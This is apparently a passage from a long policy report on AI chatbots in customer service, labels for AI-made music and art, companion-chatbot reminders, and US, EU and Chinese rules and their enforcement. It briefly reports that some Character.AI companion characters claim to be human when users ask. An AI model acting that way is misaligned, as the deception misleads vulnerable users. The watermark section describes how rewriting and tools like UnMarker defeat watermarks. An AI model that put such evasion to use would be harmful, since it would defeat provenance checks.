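The trials at Alibaba and T-Tech covered matters such as refunds and referral bonuses, where a bad answer usually costs little. In banking, a delay can cost much more. Under American rules, a customer who loses her debit card is liable for at most $50 of a thief's spending if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss. If she takes longer, she can owe up to $500. Telling a chatbot may legally count as telling the bank, but if the bot misunderstood her and she kept no record, she could have trouble proving she reported the loss.

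In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, described bank customers stuck in loops of unhelpful chatbot replies with no way to reach a person. It warned that a chatbot might not recognise that a customer was disputing a payment, even though a dispute can legally oblige the bank to investigate. The regulator relied partly on complaints, which are good evidence that such failures happen but can't show how often.

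Someone claiming benefits can't switch to another provider, and may be unable to pay rent if a payment doesn't arrive. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration put an AI agent on its national phone line. Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested such a bot under the previous administration and shelved it. Their account justifies asking for the test results, but it doesn't show how many claimants the new system has failed.

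Even a low error rate could do a lot of damage in such a service. T-Tech's reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the work they checked from the new agent, well below the company's limit of 5%. At that rate, a benefits office that took a million calls a month would make critical errors in about 7,000 of them. Human staff make critical errors too, so the office would need to know their error rate before deciding whether the AI was worse.

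### Call-centre jobs

Call centres have begun to employ fewer people. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such falls since at least 2009. The United States has lost about 106,000 customer service representatives since 2023, or 3.7%, according to official figures quoted by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The timing fits the spread of AI, but companies also cut jobs for other reasons.

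The industry is still growing in the Philippines, where its trade association reported a 4% rise in staff to 1.68 million (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). That figure includes other outsourced office work, so it isn't directly comparable with Revelio's. Companies may also be moving some of the remaining jobs to cheaper countries. But Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that hiring is slowing even in the Philippines, while revenue continues to rise.

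Young workers may lose the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work. Experienced workers' employment held steady. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that 30–45% of American call-centre staff leave each year, so call centres can shrink without dismissing anyone. Customers will notice if the number of human agents falls faster than the number of problems that still need them.

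## Can people recognise AI-made work, and do labels and reminders change anything?

Most people can't reliably tell AI-made songs, pictures and poems from human ones, so they depend on somebody telling them. A label lowers their opinion of a work, but it may not change whether they keep reading or how much they would pay. Reminding people that a companion chatbot is a machine probably does even less, because most users already know.

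### Guessing who made it

The best-known figure comes from a survey Ipsos carried out for Deezer in October 2025. Wendel reports that 9,000 people in eight countries listened to three tracks and tried to say which were fully AI-generated, and 97% failed. All three were rock tracks, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two came from AI software and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

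The figure is less damning than it sounds, because participants presumably had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass, and someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. But random guessers would still have passed about four times as often as the participants did. Perhaps these AI tracks were unusually convincing, the old recording sounded artificial, or Ipsos counted "don't know" as a wrong answer. A test with three clips can't show how well people judge music in general.

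In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one human-made and one generated with Suno and shared on Reddit. When the pairing was random, listeners who picked one song as the AI one were right 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. Many listeners said they had based their choice on the voice.

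Those percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said both songs were AI-generated, neither was, or they couldn't tell. Across all answers, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time. Long experience playing an instrument and prior knowledge of AI music both helped. Outside an experiment, though, listeners rarely have a similar human song for comparison.

Results also depend heavily on which AI songs the researchers choose. In *Melody or Machine*, a 2025 paper on detecting synthetic music, people heard two songs and chose the more realistic one. Songs from some generators ranked above human ones. Songs from the generator Udio scored much higher in the researchers' own collection than in an existing one. Under the usual formula for such rankings, the gap means that listeners would pick the researchers' Udio song as more realistic about 77% of the time.

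People do slightly better with pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. The participants were readers of a blog who chose to take the test, so the general public might do worse.

When judging writing, people often rely on the wrong clues. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs that a human had written a personal profile, though a language model can easily produce both. In another experiment they cite, readers judged AI-generated poems to be human-written more often than poems by famous poets.

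Most of this material dates from early 2025 or before. Generators have improved since, and audiences may have become better at spotting AI work, but a law that relied on them to do so unaided would already have failed most of them.

### Finding out after the applause

The Velvet Sundown had about one million monthly listeners before its origin became known, according to the Jerusalem Post. Some probably came because of the argument over whether the band was real. Doubters pointed mainly to the artificial-looking photographs and to four musicians who had left no trace online. If the makers had invented better biographies, listeners might not have recognised the music as AI-made from the songs alone.

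Similarly, in the picture test, people believed that a human had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while other people believed this of the same pictures only 55% of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-generated favourite that they thought was human work.

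Supporters of labels can fairly say that many of these people would have wanted to know the pictures were AI-made. Opponents can reply that these people enjoyed the pictures, and that a label would have spoiled a harmless pleasure. The test can't show whether people liked the pictures because they thought a human had made them, or whether liking the pictures led them to think a human had made them.

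An openly artificial act can succeed too. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her lyrics into R&B songs by an invented singer, Xania Monet. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a multimillion-dollar record deal for Xania Monet in autumn 2025. Because Jones writes the lyrics herself, her success is limited evidence about demand for fully AI-generated songs.

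### Half the uploads, hardly any of the listening

AI-generated tracks make up a large share of new music but a tiny share of what people play, according to figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and AppleInsider. Ross's *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals* (2026) describes how SubmitHub, a music promotion company with its own AI detector, analysed more than a million releases. In addition to the 40% in the headline, SubmitHub found that 15% of releases contained AI-generated audio that people had modified.

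| | Fully AI-generated share of new music | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, late 2025 | More than 34% | About 0.5% |
| Deezer, mid-2026 | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | More than a third | Below 0.5% |
| SubmitHub, July 2026 | 23% | Not measured |

The first column can be large because a song now costs almost nothing to make. One person can generate and upload hundreds in a week, even if nobody is waiting to hear them. Each song competes with decades of recorded music, and most new songs struggle to find an audience, whoever makes them.

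Fraud also encourages mass uploading, because a million fake plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but a hundred plays of each of 10,000 songs might not. Deezer found that 8% of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent in 2025. Its upper estimate for fully AI-generated tracks is 85%, up from 70% in November 2025. If these upper estimates are right, genuine listening to AI music made up about 0.15% of Deezer's streams in late 2025 and between 0.15% and 0.45% in mid-2026, so it may have tripled or not grown at all.

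Streaming services also keep the second figure low. Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations and says this is why they get a small share of listening. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million of them, according to Wendel. Spotify said that month that it had removed more than 50 million AI and spam tracks from recommendations over the previous year (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). The low figures are therefore weak evidence that listeners have rejected AI music, since many have never had the chance to choose it or reject it.

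They are also compatible with Deezer's finding that nearly 57% of its new subscribers arrived with at least one AI track in their playlists. If each subscriber has 500 tracks, and one track in 600 is AI-generated and these are distributed at random, about 57% of subscribers will have at least one. Labels would then surprise many people once or twice, but would rarely affect an evening's listening.

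### A lower rating, but the same price

Researchers measure the effect of a label by showing people the same work with different labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people read passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Readers favoured the passages they thought a human had written. They could treat the same stylistic feature as a strength under one label and a weakness under the other.

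Other experiments have found a similar penalty for paintings, music and news. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the penalty for AI-generated creative writing persisted even when the researchers took steps to reduce it. Opinion may also be becoming more negative. Wendel reports that in the second Deezer survey, from 2026, 37% of Americans called AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points in a year.

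It is less clear that people act on these opinions. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a person or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it as those who saw the human label, and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to finish it.

This finding seriously weakens the case that labels will protect artists' income, but it comes from one story that participants had already begun. Readers may ignore an "AI" label when they want to know how a plot ends, but might well avoid a novel with that label when choosing between two they haven't started.

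Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated music from a user's searches. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter such music out. The number who turn the switch on may be better evidence of demand than the survey, though it will probably understate demand because many people never change their settings.

Labels do little to make written arguments less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans. The messages were about equally persuasive whether participants were told that an AI model wrote them, told that a human expert did, or told nothing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels in Britain made people think content was less accurate but had few wider effects.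 The EU's duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest may therefore give readers information they want without making them much harder to persuade.

All these experiments put the label where participants would see it. Someone streaming music with her phone in her pocket won't see a small icon beside the track, and a smart speaker has no screen to show it.

The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which people understood "AI Generated" as a description of how content was made, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. "AI Generated" would therefore suit Randy Travis's song, while the other two labels would wrongly suggest an intent to mislead.

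### What a missing label suggests

Once some works carry AI labels, people may assume that humans made the rest. Psychologists found a similar problem with warnings on false news stories, which made readers more likely to believe the stories without a warning. They call this the implied truth effect.

Labels would often miss AI use if they relied on what musicians declare. SubmitHub's analysis suggests that nearly a third of creators who said they hadn't used AI may have done so, according to Ultimate Classic Rock (2026). SubmitHub supplies its detector to other music companies, so it benefits when people worry about undeclared AI, and some of these creators may not have used it. But even if the true share were half as large, about one in six creators who declared "no AI" would have used it.

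A service could reduce this problem by labelling songs it has checked differently from songs nobody has checked, instead of leaving both unlabelled. That would be more honest, but it would mark many human musicians as "unverified", including those whose records came out long before AI could generate vocals.

Leaving everything unlabelled can also harm human artists. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. They trusted the profiles attributed to AI less, but only when they believed the set mixed human and AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies this finding to Amazon, where readers know that some books are AI-generated but can't tell which, so they may suspect any author.

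### Telling customers, and reminding companions

Disclosure can sharply change behaviour when people don't already know they are talking to a machine. In a field experiment published in 2019, Luo and colleagues had either a voice bot or a human make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A bot that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled staff. When it said at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by about 80%. Voice bots have improved since and customers are more used to them, so the drop might be smaller now. But the result explains why a company might prefer not to disclose, and why a legal duty to do so can make a difference.

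People who use a companion chatbot have usually chosen it because it is a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager who died in 2024, talked to his characters on a screen that always displayed a notice that everything they said was made up. In the British experiment on chatbot warmth, people knew they were talking to AI and still grew more attached to the friendlier versions. Knowing that AI is involved doesn't always reduce its benefits either, as the Swedish trial of online therapy for social anxiety showed.

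The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminders could even strengthen attachment. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and that confiding in anyone tends to increase closeness. A notice that says "I am not human" might therefore reassure a bullied teenager that he can safely tell the chatbot his secrets.

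They also warn that reminders could distress people. A lonely woman who has just told her AI companion about her divorce may feel lonelier if she is then reminded that nobody is there. They fear that, in the most extreme cases, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

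This argument supports further research but doesn't show that reminders cause harm. The final message shows that one user had the thought, but not that a reminder prompted it. Users who already know that a companion is artificial might also ignore reminders, as people ignore cookie banners. An experiment could test the effects of reminders by showing them to a randomly chosen group of users, then comparing that group's mood and attachment with other users' over several months. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius also want researchers to study the wording of reminders, according to Michigan State University (2026).

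Their concern about timing is persuasive even without such an experiment. New York's reminder appears after three hours, so it mostly reaches the heaviest users, who may be the most attached. It also appears whether the user is discussing a film or describing a plan to hurt himself. Legislators could let a provider postpone the reminder during a crisis, as long as the provider still refers the user to a crisis service.

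Legislators could also focus on the moments when a user may mistake a chatbot for a person. Some Character.AI characters, for example, claim to be human when a user asks. Requiring chatbots to answer that question honestly would correct the mistake without interrupting users who never made it. It wouldn't make a companion any less absorbing, so legislators who want to prevent dependence would still have to regulate how the chatbot behaves.

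## Can the rules reach the products that do the harm?

Many people confide in chatbots that weren't marketed for that, so a law that defines a product by its advertised purpose can miss the use that worries its supporters. Laws that define chatbots by what they can do cover more products. But most of the stricter duties in these laws protect only children, so companies first have to find out which users are children. Someone also has to enforce the rules, and several of the main American ones don't take effect until 2027.

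### A depressed man and a general-purpose chatbot

Suppose Victor has been depressed since his divorce. Every night he spends an hour talking about it to a general-purpose chatbot, which remembers their earlier conversations and takes him through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The chatbot's maker has never advertised it for therapy or companionship.

If Victor lives in Illinois, the state's ban on AI therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, probably doesn't cover his chatbot. The company can say that it provides a tool for answering questions, and that Victor alone decided to use it for his depression. A regulator could reply that the chatbot leads him through treatment exercises, and that the Act's declared purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Either reading is possible, but courts tend to narrowly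 interpret laws that impose penalties, which favors the company. The Act's rule against chatbots offering empathy doesn't help the regulator, because it binds licensed professionals, not software companies.

In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, the consumer advocates Williams and Winters (2025) call a ban on therapy by chatbots "a clear bright-line rule". The rule is clear enough when a product is named TherapistGPT, but Victor's chatbot can give him the same exercises and probably remain lawful.

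California's SB 243 probably covers the chatbot, because a chatbot only has to be capable of meeting a user's social needs to count as a companion under the law. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this definition likely includes some general-purpose chatbots that can recall past interactions. Its exemption for bots used only for practical tasks doesn't apply, because Victor uses his for something else. But SB 243 does little for him, because the company must refer him to a crisis service if he talks about suicide but doesn't have to check whether the exercises help.

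Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties in the proposed EU KIDS Act apply by default unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. The chatbot therefore couldn't normally use what Victor told it the night before, and its maker would have to avoid designs likely to make him dependent, but only until he proved he was over 18.

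California will soon have a similar default. Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces SB 243's provisions for minors, including the reminder every three hours. From July 2027, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. According to Eichen and Leong, those protections include a risk assessment before release, independent audits, and default settings that switch off memory and push notifications. A company that identifies minors and keeps them out avoids most of these duties.

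### Ways round a rule

Renaming a product works best as a way around laws about therapy. Illinois's exemption for self-help materials gives a company good reason to call its therapy bot a wellness coach. A court might doubt that a bot replying to one person's troubles counts as "materials", but the company may take that risk. A new name wouldn't help under SB 243. The company would have to remove the chatbot's memory and argue that it can no longer sustain a relationship. That would at least change the product, though users would have to explain their problems again in each conversation.

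Offering a product free helps a company avoid the rules mainly under AB 1609, California's customer service law, which has a loosely worded exclusion for services with a free option. The Illinois ban covers anyone who provides therapy to the public, and SB 243 covers anyone who makes a companion available to Californians, so neither depends on payment.

Those laws also apply to companies abroad that serve people in the state. But Illinois would struggle to collect a $10,000 fine from a developer in Cyprus with no American office or bank account. App stores are easier to find, and both China's companion rules and the KIDS Act proposal impose duties on them. But app stores can do nothing about a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation.

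A company can also comply on paper. Under AB 1609's good-faith clause, a retailer with a forecast of call volumes, a staffing plan and a weekly report would have a decent defence even if many customers waited 40 minutes. However, the clause applies only to the time limits, so it would not protect a company whose chatbot claims to be human or gives customers no way to ask for an agent. A prosecutor would therefore have an easier case against a company whose bot never recognises the word "agent" than against one with a slow queue.

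### Users who go elsewhere

Users can get round a restriction too. In spring 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian software developers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Some developers may have gone back to working without AI, so the recovery doesn't show how many evaded the block.

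Age checks for pornography in American states had a similar effect. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. These percentages are of different totals, so they don't show that nearly everyone switched sites. Search data also can't separate teenagers from adults.

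Neither study covers companions, whose users may be less willing to switch because they are attached to a particular character. But those who do switch may move to a company that ignores the safety rules as well as the age limit. Data on where Character.AI's teenage users went after it barred them from open-ended chats would be much better evidence.

### Whether breaking AB 1609 would pay

In a June letter opposing AB 1609, CalChamber (2026) warned of "significant operational and compliance costs". A company might compare those costs with the penalty it expects to pay. In the following example, every figure except the statutory penalties is invented.

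A retailer would need 60 more agents to answer every request within 15 minutes. At $50,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year. If the retailer hires nobody, it has a 5% chance each year of a prosecution in which the state proves 200 violations. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for the first and $10,000 for each of the other 199, or $1,995,000 in total. Five per cent of that is about $100,000, so ignoring the law saves the retailer $2.9 million a year on average, and would still save it about $1 million if prosecution were certain.

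The result depends heavily on how many violations the state can prove. AB 1609 doesn't specify whether each late call is a separate violation, but its higher penalty for "each subsequent violation" suggests it might be. The retailer could also comply more cheaply by hiring 15 agents, for $750,000 a year, and booking most callers for the next day.

| | 200 violations proved | 2,000 violations proved |
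|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1,995,000 | $19,995,000 |
| Expected penalty at a 5% chance of prosecution | $99,750 | $999,750 |
| Chance of prosecution above which 60 agents are cheaper | None | 15% |
| Chance of prosecution above which 15 agents and appointments are cheaper | 38% | 3.8% |

With 2,000 violations and a 5% chance of prosecution, the retailer would still refuse to hire 60 agents but would hire 15. In this case, the appointment option makes the law cheaper to obey than to break. Courts may impose less than the maximum, which would make breaking the law more attractive. Legal fees, bad publicity and managers who prefer to obey the law would make compliance more likely.

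### What private lawsuits would add

A private right of action would make the retailer's risk depend less on how busy prosecutors are. Suppose AB 1609 let customers sue for $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, as SB 243 does, and 100,000 of the retailer's customers waited too long in a year. If one in 200 sued and won, the retailer would owe $500,000 plus their legal fees. A class action covering all 100,000 customers would put $100 million at stake, unless the retailer's terms required individual arbitration. Courts would also have to decide whether a lost hour counts as an injury.

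But such sums attract weak claims as well as good ones. California's 1967 wiretapping law lets people seek $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs' lawyers have used it to bring many suits over ordinary chat windows on company websites. A company may settle a claim it could defeat if winning would cost more than settling. Legislators could reduce the number of weak claims by giving a company 30 days to fix a customer's problem before she can sue. Many customers would probably prefer the fix to a lawsuit.

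### How a good detector mislabels human songs

Services that don't want to rely on musicians' declarations need a way to recognise AI music. Most detectors are programs trained to tell known human recordings from known AI ones. Some look for traces that listeners can't hear. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Deezer's researchers showed that the step in which many generators build a full-quality sound wave leaves small, regular peaks in the song's frequencies.

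Those traces can disappear. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), a detector from the same team was right 99.8% of the time in the laboratory, but the researchers warned that it could fail when someone altered the audio or used an unfamiliar generator. Shifting the pitch slightly or recompressing the file may be enough. Deezer also reported 99.8% accuracy for its commercial detector in January 2026. This is the company's own figure for a product it sells, and it doesn't show how many of the errors are human songs mislabelled as AI.

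If the detector is wrong about 0.2% of human songs and 0.2% of AI songs, then on a day when 90,000 of each arrive, it would correctly flag 89,820 AI songs and wrongly flag 180 human ones. Only one flag in 500 would be wrong, but at that rate the detector would mislabel about 66,000 human songs a year as AI.

The proportion of wrong flags gets much higher if the service scans its old catalogue, where AI music is rare. With 100 million human songs and one million AI songs, the same detector would correctly flag 998,000 and wrongly flag 200,000, so one flagged song in six would be human. If it were wrong 1% of the time, about half the flagged songs would be human. A service can avoid many of these mistakes by not scanning recordings made before AI music generators existed, but that doesn't protect new human bands.

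Detectors for writing have a worse record. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer ones can be far better, and one that Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested raised almost no false alarms on longer passages. Even so, a publisher shouldn't reject a novel because of a detector's result alone, since the author may have no way to prove she wrote it.

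### Watermarks

A watermark is evidence of AI origin that the generator itself adds to its output. A music generator hides a faint pattern in the sound that software with the right key can find. A text generator can use a secret key to divide possible words into two groups and choose slightly more often from one of them. In a 200-word passage by a human, about 100 words will come from the favoured group by chance. Fewer than one in 50,000 such passages would contain 130 or more, so checking for the watermark rarely misidentifies human writing as AI-generated.

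Watermarks fail mostly because they are lost. Rewriting text replaces many of the favoured words that carry the watermark. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (Wen et al., 2025) found that none of the audio watermarks it examined survived every distortion tested. UnMarker, a tool Kassis and Hengartner published in 2025, cut the detection rate of even the most robust image watermarks they tested to at most 43%. Signed metadata is even easier to lose, because a screenshot or a new recording doesn't carry it over.

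A watermark is therefore good evidence that a generator made something, but the lack of one is almost no evidence either way. The owner of a downloadable model can't stop users from removing the code that adds the watermark. Article 50's marking duty will work best on people who use a mainstream generator and don't try to hide it. That may be most people, but it probably doesn't include those who upload thousands of songs to collect royalties fraudulently.

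### Proving one's age

Laws that treat children differently need a way to identify them. In California, the operating system of a phone or computer will ask for a user's age at set-up and send each app the user's age bracket, one of four. The app's maker can rely on that information, according to Eichen and Leong. If someone uses a chatbot through a browser, as Victor does, the company will probably need stronger evidence. Draft state regulations would accept an age estimate from a photo of the user's face, a government identity document, or a cryptographic proof, but not the user's word.

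Age checks are weaker in apps than in browsers. An app relies on the age somebody typed when setting up the device, so a 14-year-old with his father's old tablet may count as an adult, but in a browser Victor has to scan his face.

Software that estimates age from faces also makes mistakes near the age limit. If it is typically wrong by three years, many 16-year-olds will pass as 19. A company can raise the cut-off to 21, but it will then have to ask many 19-year-olds for identity documents.

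Those documents can leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained identity photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. For Victor the harm could be greater, because the company might be able to connect his legal name with a year of conversations about his depression. A cryptographic proof would avoid this by confirming only that he is over 18. In April 2026, the European Commission announced an age-verification app meant to support a minimum age for social media (Euronews, 2026). Chatbot companies could use the same kind of proof.

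New York will soon face the same trade-off. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051 on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. The law bars chatbots from doing 12 things with minors, including flattering them and simulating emotional relationships. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), companies must remove these features for New Yorkers or establish that a user is an adult. Adults may therefore have to choose between an age check and a less friendly chatbot.

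Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have copied from social media policy. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. Her objection is reasonable for safeguards that suit everyone, such as a suicide protocol, because nobody has to prove their age. But parental controls also depend on the company knowing which accounts belong to children, and a teenager can open another account without telling his parents.

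### Enforcement so far

AB 1609, S9051 and nearly all of Adam's Law haven't taken effect, so they have no enforcement record. The KIDS Act is still a proposal. The EU's labelling duties began only in August 2026, so even a prompt investigation might not have finished. Injured users have been able to sue under SB 243 since January 2026. Illinois's ban has been in force since August 2025, but a state department enforces it rather than the courts, so the public could easily miss a small case.

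China has moved faster on labels. In February 2026 its internet regulator said it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 posts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. So a state can enforce a labelling law on a large scale, at least when it already supervises the platforms closely, but these numbers don't show what share of unlabelled content the regulator found.

European regulators have so far acted mainly under broader laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025 under general privacy law, partly because the company had no effective age check. The Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors has applied since 2024, but the European Commission took until 2026 to reach a preliminary finding, which carries no penalty, that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. Galissaire describes another preliminary finding in April,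 against Meta over children under 13. Under the KIDS Act, the authorities that supervise the AI Act would handle chatbots, and they have less experience than the officials who pursued TikTok.

Enforcement that relies on complaints can miss violations, as New York City's experience shows. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that requires companies to have their automated hiring tools checked for bias. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved, and a teenager who is growing dependent on a companion is just as unlikely to complain. AB 1609 should be easier to enforce, because customers know when they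 are waiting. Prosecutors also don't need a complaint, since an investigator with a Californian customer account can type "agent" into the chat and time the wait.
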